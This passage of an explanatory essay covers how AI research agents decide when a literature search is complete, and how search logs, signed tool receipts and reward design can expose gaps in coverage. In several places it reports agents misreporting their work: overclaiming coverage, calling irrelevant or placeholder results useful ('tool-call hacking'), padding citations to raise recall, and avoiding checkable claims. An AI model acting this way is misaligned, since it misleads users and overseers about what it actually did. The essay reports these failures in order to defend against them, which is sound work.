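For some questions, one answer also takes more searching to support than the other. The agent can stop as soon as it finds one trial of the treatment in children, but to report that nobody has run one, it needs high recall, even if the adult trials all agree. If the user asked for a complete list, as the historian of a technical term might, every missing paper is a failure, regardless of its findings.

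### How agents decide to stop

Agents usually have no stopping rule of this kind and must judge when a search is complete. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 900 questions, most of which require gathering or filtering facts from several sources. For one question, the agent must list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. The agent's answers are compared with the correct set, and it loses points for both missing and extra items.

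When the benchmark appeared in January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent answered 66% of the questions exactly right. It found only part of the correct set in about 14% of cases, found the whole set but added wrong items in another 10%, and found nothing correct in the other 10%. GPT-5 Pro was exactly right about as often (65%), but it found nothing correct more often (14%).

Gupta and colleagues describe two opposite partial failures, in which an agent either stops too early and misses the obscure items or pads the list with doubtful ones to avoid missing any. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent had the same problem but searched elsewhere and got part of the answer. The benchmark scores only final answers, though, so an incomplete list doesn't prove that the agent stopped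 too soon. It may have searched for a long time in the wrong places.

Scores have since risen sharply. The Gemini agent's average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 82% at launch. LLM Stats lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 93% in June 2026, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page lists Kimi K3 at 95% in July. On a single list, an F1 of 95% requires a recall of at least 90%. Literature searches remain harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol's recall on *ScholarQuest* is 65%. Relevance to a research topic is a matter of degree, whereas a question about countries has a fixed answer and a known set of candidates to check.

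An agent may keep searching even after it recognises that the search has become useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgements, the agents correctly called 97–100% of these results useless. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions and mostly kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer one of 284 questions, but when the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

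Telling the models in the prompt to answer after five useless results helped only partly. When the software enforced this rule by allowing only an answer at that point, the success rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and four open models rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, averaged over working and failing sources. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose own decisions to stop partly followed the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

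Longer reasoning produced the opposite error, giving up on a source too soon. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the source had failed permanently, compared with 11% with it off. But when the source recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

These were short factual questions that the agent could sometimes answer from memory, so the success rates don't carry over to literature surveys. The rule doesn't carry over either, because a run of irrelevant records is poor evidence that a literature is exhausted, even though five useless results are decent evidence that a tool is broken. In a survey, the software could respond to such a run by making the agent reword its search or switch databases. When the agent then proposes to finish, the software could draw a random sample of the unread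 records and have a separate model or a person judge them.

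## Search records and rewards that make gaps visible

A reader can sample the search results an agent didn't read, or see which synonyms its queries lacked, only if the queries and results were saved. Systematic reviewers publish much of this information about their own searches. The software around an agent could save it automatically, and developers could use it in training to reward honest reports of coverage more than overclaims.

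### What a reader needs

| Entry in the record | What the reader can find out |
|---|---|
| Exact queries, with dates | Which wordings the agent never tried, and which papers appeared too late |
| Databases and websites searched | Which papers no query could have returned |
| Number of records at each stage | Where most candidates dropped out, and how many nobody read |
| Excluded records, with reasons | Whether the agent applied the inclusion rules correctly |
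| Pages opened, beside pages cited | Which citations rest only on an abstract or a search snippet |
| Subquestions searched without result | Whether a missing topic reflects a lack of studies or a lack of searching |

Suppose the queries in the invented example returned 12,400 records, of which 2,200 were duplicates. The agent screened 200 of the remaining 10,200, excluded 140 and cited 60, but opened the full text of only 35 of those 60. These counts reveal the 10,000 records the agent never screened, which the reference list doesn't show.

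### Reporting rules in medicine

Most medical reviewers follow PRISMA, a set of rules for reporting systematic reviews. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* contains a 27-item checklist and a template for a flow diagram, which shows how many records the reviewers found, screened, excluded and kept. According to *PRISMA2020*, an article about software for drawing these diagrams, the 2020 template added counts of records removed before screening, including by automation tools, and of full texts that reviewers sought but couldn't obtain. Both additions suit agents, which discard many records automatically and often hit paywalls. The same article cites an assessment in which only half of the reviews had a flow diagram, and most of the diagrams were poor.

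A companion checklist, *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), covers the search itself. Its 16 items include every database searched, each query copied exactly as run, any limits on language or date, the date of the last search and the number of records from each source. The search date matters because databases grow quickly. MEDLINE added more than 900,000 indexed citations in the 2018 fiscal year. Readers can use the record counts to test the search by repeating it. If a repeat for the same period returns a very different number, the published query probably contains an error or the database has changed.

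An agent's search is harder to repeat, since a web search engine may rank pages differently the next day. The record therefore needs to include the lists of results, which are optional under PRISMA-S, and how far down each list the agent read. In one PRISMA-S example, the reviewers reported screening the first five pages of Google results, or 50 records.

Many reviewers don't report enough to repeat their searches. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite a finding that even among reviews with a librarian co-author, only 64% had reproducible searches. *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews* (Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés, 2019) examined freely available reviews from January 2018. By its count, about 340 had searched PubMed, but only 137 of these (40%) gave a search that a reader could repeat. An agent's software could easily do better, because it already has the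 exact text of every query.

### Checks that catch missed studies

Reviewers also use checks that can find search errors and recover missed studies, since reporting a search doesn't improve it. In a PRESS review (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies), a second specialist examines the search, ideally before anyone runs it. *Designing a framework for curriculum building in systematic review competencies for librarians* lists what the specialist checks: the translation of the question into a search, operators, subject headings, free-text words, spelling and syntax, and limits and filters.

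Such a review could catch many errors, since 92.7% of the 137 repeatable searches contained at least one and 78.1% contained one that could lower recall. Missing synonyms affected 54.0% of the searches, and missing word variants, such as plurals, affected 49.6%. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues didn't measure how many relevant studies each literature review missed, and some of these errors may have had no effect. An agent that searches by meaning needs no operators or subject headings, but it can still misread the question or try too few wordings. A second model could check the agent's planned queries for these faults before the first search.

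Two people screening the same records independently miss far fewer studies than one. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, cite a randomised trial in which single screeners missed 13.4% of relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. If the two screeners' mistakes were unrelated, and a study was lost only when both missed it, pairs would miss

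0.134 × 0.134 ≈ 0.018

or 1.8%. The true figure is only slightly higher, so the mistakes seem to have been mostly unrelated. Two runs of one model would probably share more of their mistakes and gain less. The cost of single screening also varies widely. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* reports a median loss of 5% from an earlier comparison, with a range from 0% to 58%. It also cites a study in which single screening changed the conclusions substantially in three of six cases, and another in which it changed none.

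Checking the reference lists of included papers can recover studies lost at either stage. Preston, Carroll and colleagues (2015), in *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, examined nine reviews that had included 302 publications. Searches of MEDLINE and Embase had found 256 of these (85%), and the reference lists contained another 24, which brought the total to 93%. More than half of the 24 came from a single review, so most reviews gained little. Of the 22 publications that neither method found, 12 existed only as abstracts.

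The evidence on screening errors comes from a single case. In a review described by Affengruber and colleagues, two screeners had wrongly excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications because the titles and abstracts gave too little information. The reviewers found all 11 by checking reference lists. This method may help because other papers' descriptions of a study can include details missing from its abstract, but it is subject to citation bias.

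### Why software should keep the record

An agent's own account of its search is poor evidence, as OverclaimBench showed by comparing agents' reports with their transcripts. The software that carries out the model's search requests is a better source because it can log each search without relying on the model's memory or honesty. The log has to include subagents' searches too.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system of this kind. After each tool call, the software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and digital fingerprints of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge one. The model then labels each claim in its answer with its source, such as a tool's output or an inference, and the software checks the claims against the receipts.

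On 1,800 constructed answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted error, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Each check took less than 15 milliseconds. The planted errors were simple, such as changing three emails to five, so the rates may be lower for claims in a real survey. The models labelled their claims in only 85% to 92% of cases, and the system treats an unlabelled answer as having no evidence.

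NabaOS accepts an agent's claim that it found nothing if the search returned zero results. This check would need to change for literature surveys, where a search for side effects might return 600 records but no eligible studies. The claim would then be true even though the count isn't zero. To check it, the software would have to record how many of the 600 records the agent screened and why it excluded each one.

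A log can prove that the agent opened a page, but not that it understood the page or used it properly. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore reports whether a record is intact separately from whether the evidence supports the claim. A log also omits any paper that no query returned, though it can show where the agent didn't search.

### Tool messages that cause overclaims

Some overclaims start with the messages search tools give the agent. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the tool reported "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched and 20 was the most it could return. Another tool reported searching a document's full text when it had stopped after a million characters.

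Jeffries wrote a clear version of each faulty message and tested both versions on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The underlying result and the user's question were the same for both. Each percentage in the table comes from 120 answers.

| What the original message left out or blurred | Answers that overclaimed, original wording | Answers that overclaimed, clear wording |
|---|---|---|
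| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| That more documents matched | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier came from | 100% | 94% |

Clear wording removed most of the first three kinds of error but hardly any of the identifier errors. The archive numbered documents and page scans separately, and nearly every document number also belonged to an unrelated scan. Users asked for a scan number when the tool's output contained only a document number. Even with the clear label, only 7 of 120 answers said the output contained no scan number. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the difference, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs. A literature agent's software could similarly look up every identifier and check that it leads to the paper named in the report.

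The faulty messages misled AI verifiers too. Jeffries gave three verifiers the same false answers with each version of the message. All three accepted all 30 answers containing one of the first three kinds of error when the message had its original wording, and rejected all 30 when it had the clear wording. In a further test on 46 false answers written by agents, verifiers that were given the missing facts still accepted the answers 61% of the time when asked whether they were supported, but never when asked whether they were correct. A reviewer who receives an agent's search record should therefore be asked whether the report's claims about coverage are correct, as well as whether the cited sources support its text.

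The rates don't show how common such messages are, because Jeffries built the cases from known faults in one system. The agents also saw only one tool result and couldn't search again. Some of the clear messages added instructions to the facts, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the facts alone might have helped less. But Jeffries also had coding agents inspect two other agent systems, the popular open-source OpenClaw and Hermes, and the coding agents found a misleading message in each. OpenClaw has accepted a correction.

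A search log that records "20 results" but omits the 4,772 matches will mislead a reader who audits it, just as the agent was misled.

### A coverage statement

Few readers will open a full log, so the report needs a short summary of it. This vague version would fit almost any survey:

> We conducted a comprehensive search of the literature. As with any review, some relevant studies may be missing.

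A useful version for the 60-paper example might read:

> On 1 December 2026, the agent ran 12 queries in PubMed and Semantic Scholar, which returned 10,200 different records. It screened 200 titles and abstracts, excluded 140 (90 for the wrong patients, 50 for the wrong study design) and cited the other 60 in its report. It read 35 of these in full and only the abstracts of the remaining 25. The 60 papers cover effectiveness, patients and dose. One query on side effects found no eligible study among the 40 records screened, so that question remains open. The agent left 10,000 records unread. A separate model checked a random 300 of them and found one eligible study, which suggests that the report is missing about 33 eligible studies, though there could be as many as 155. This estimate excludes papers that no query returned. The search record lists all queries, results and exclusions.

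A doctor who reads the second statement knows to look elsewhere for side effects. The software can fill in nearly all the numbers, but "read 35 of these in full" should strictly be "opened 35 of these", because the log is only proof that the papers were opened.

### Credit for disclosed gaps

Developers could also change what training rewards. In the earlier model of the incentive to overclaim, admitting a gap costs *d*, and a false claim of full coverage costs *L* if the grader catches it (probability *q*). If the grader gives back a credit *c* for disclosing the gap, admitting it scores better whenever

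*d* − *c* < *q* × *L*

With *d* = 0.10, *L* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.10, the credit has to be above 0.05 and below 0.10. At 0.10 or more, an agent could score at least as well by skipping part of the work and admitting it as by finishing.

An agent could try to earn the credit with a blanket disclaimer. The grader can prevent this by crediting only specific gaps that match the search record. Suppose the record shows that the agent never searched for one of four subquestions. If the agent names only that subquestion in its report, it gets full marks. If it writes that all four may be incomplete, its recall is 100% but its precision is 25%, for an F1 of 40%. If it writes only that studies may be missing, it gets nothing. Jeffries used a similar rule when grading answers, where a hedge excused a claim only if it covered the specific value in question.

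This rule can't assess a warning about something outside the record. An agent might rightly warn that it may have missed trials published in Chinese, and a grader that penalised every unconfirmed warning would teach it to omit such warnings. It seems better to leave them unscored.

### Penalties for claims the record contradicts

A log makes some false claims much easier to catch. If the software catches nine in ten agents that falsely claim to have read all 60 papers, *q* rises to 0.90 and the expected penalty for the false claim rises to 0.45, compared with 0.10 for admitting the gap. Basu's results suggest that such detection rates are possible for simple claims.

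The agent can avoid the penalty by making no claims that can be checked against the log, as GPT-5.6 Terra did in its review of the 221 modules. Requiring a coverage statement with numbers from the software prevents this.

The agent can also open all 60 papers without reading them. Agents already make searches they don't use. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They trained an agent, DeepResearcher+, with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. Of its tool calls, 94.6% were web searches and only 3.2% opened web pages. They also tested DeepResearcher, a version with fewer tools and the same kinds of reward. When they replaced a tool's results with the single word "content", the agent often wrote that it had found the information it needed.

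Their remedy rewards the agent for depending on its evidence. After each search, the agent must label the results helpful or unhelpful and cite the ones it used. In a sample of steps, the software replaces the cited text with something unrelated and measures the drop in the agent's probability of labeling the results helpful. The reward equals that drop, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.20 earns 0.70. The full method also rewards valid citations and answers that match the cited evidence. It raised the share of answers judged correct from 61.7% with DeepResearcher+ to 67.2% on one set of questions, and from 67.4% to 78.0% on another.

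The questions were short and factual, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B, was small. It had also trained on examples from GPT-5 beforehand, which may account for some of the gain. The method could also teach the agent to trust plausible text that is false. When the agent calls its results unhelpful, the software inserts an invented passage that looks relevant and rewards the agent for becoming more favourable. For a literature survey, a simpler test would be to ask the agent about a detail that appears in a cited paper's full text but not in its abstract.

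### Rewards for searching more

Some developers reward the amount of searching directly. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives an agent a score of

min(number of tool calls ÷ 6, 1)

so that calls beyond the sixth earn nothing. The cap limits pointless searching, but six pointless calls still earn the full score. *LexiHorizon* (2026) pays its bonus for search effort only if the final answer earns some credit, because an unconditional bonus would encourage extra calls. This works when a grader can recognise a correct answer. In a survey, a grader who overlooks the missing side effects would pay the bonus anyway.

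More searching can also make citations less reliable. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of citations whose source supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the cited pages were still almost always relevant. The fall may be somewhat exaggerated, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

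### Scores on hidden seeds

The most direct reward for coverage is recall on a list of seed papers that the agent is never shown. With 20 seeds, the score for a single report is very imprecise, but training averages over many reports. Across 500 tasks with 20 seeds each, chance would shift an average recall of 70% by only about one percentage point. Averaging doesn't remove a seed set's bias towards well-known papers, so the agent would learn to favour those papers.

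An agent can raise its seed score by padding its citations. In the invented example, it could reach 100% recall by citing all 10,000 unread records, though its precision would fall to 1%. The reward therefore needs a penalty for irrelevant citations. That penalty can't be based on the seeds, because a paper that isn't a seed may still be relevant, so someone has to judge a sample of the citations for relevance.

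Checking that links work and pages are on topic would miss much of the padding. Onweller and colleagues found that across 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported their claims. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains an agent with a stricter reward, based on a judge's ratings of whether the cited text supports each claim and whether it is relevant. But the judge sees all the sources for a claim together, so a useless source may still pass if it is cited alongside a good one.

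Two papers tested related rewards on simpler tasks. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) gives an agent 1.25 points for a search that retrieves a known target document, 1 point for stopping once it has the document, and 0.25 for looking in the right kind of source without finding it. A literature survey has no single document that marks the end of the search, so the reward for stopping wouldn't carry over. *PROGRESS* (2026) compares the agent's queries with those of a teacher model and rewards the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The trained agent answered multi-step questions better than earlier search agents. In a survey, though, this reward would pass on the teacher's omissions and penalize good queries that the teacher didn't make.

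Hidden papers would avoid that problem if they came from sources other than a model's own searches. Developers would also need to keep some seeds and topics out of training. An agent trained on a coverage score will learn whatever raises that score, and only a test the agent hasn't trained on can show whether it has become better at finding papers.
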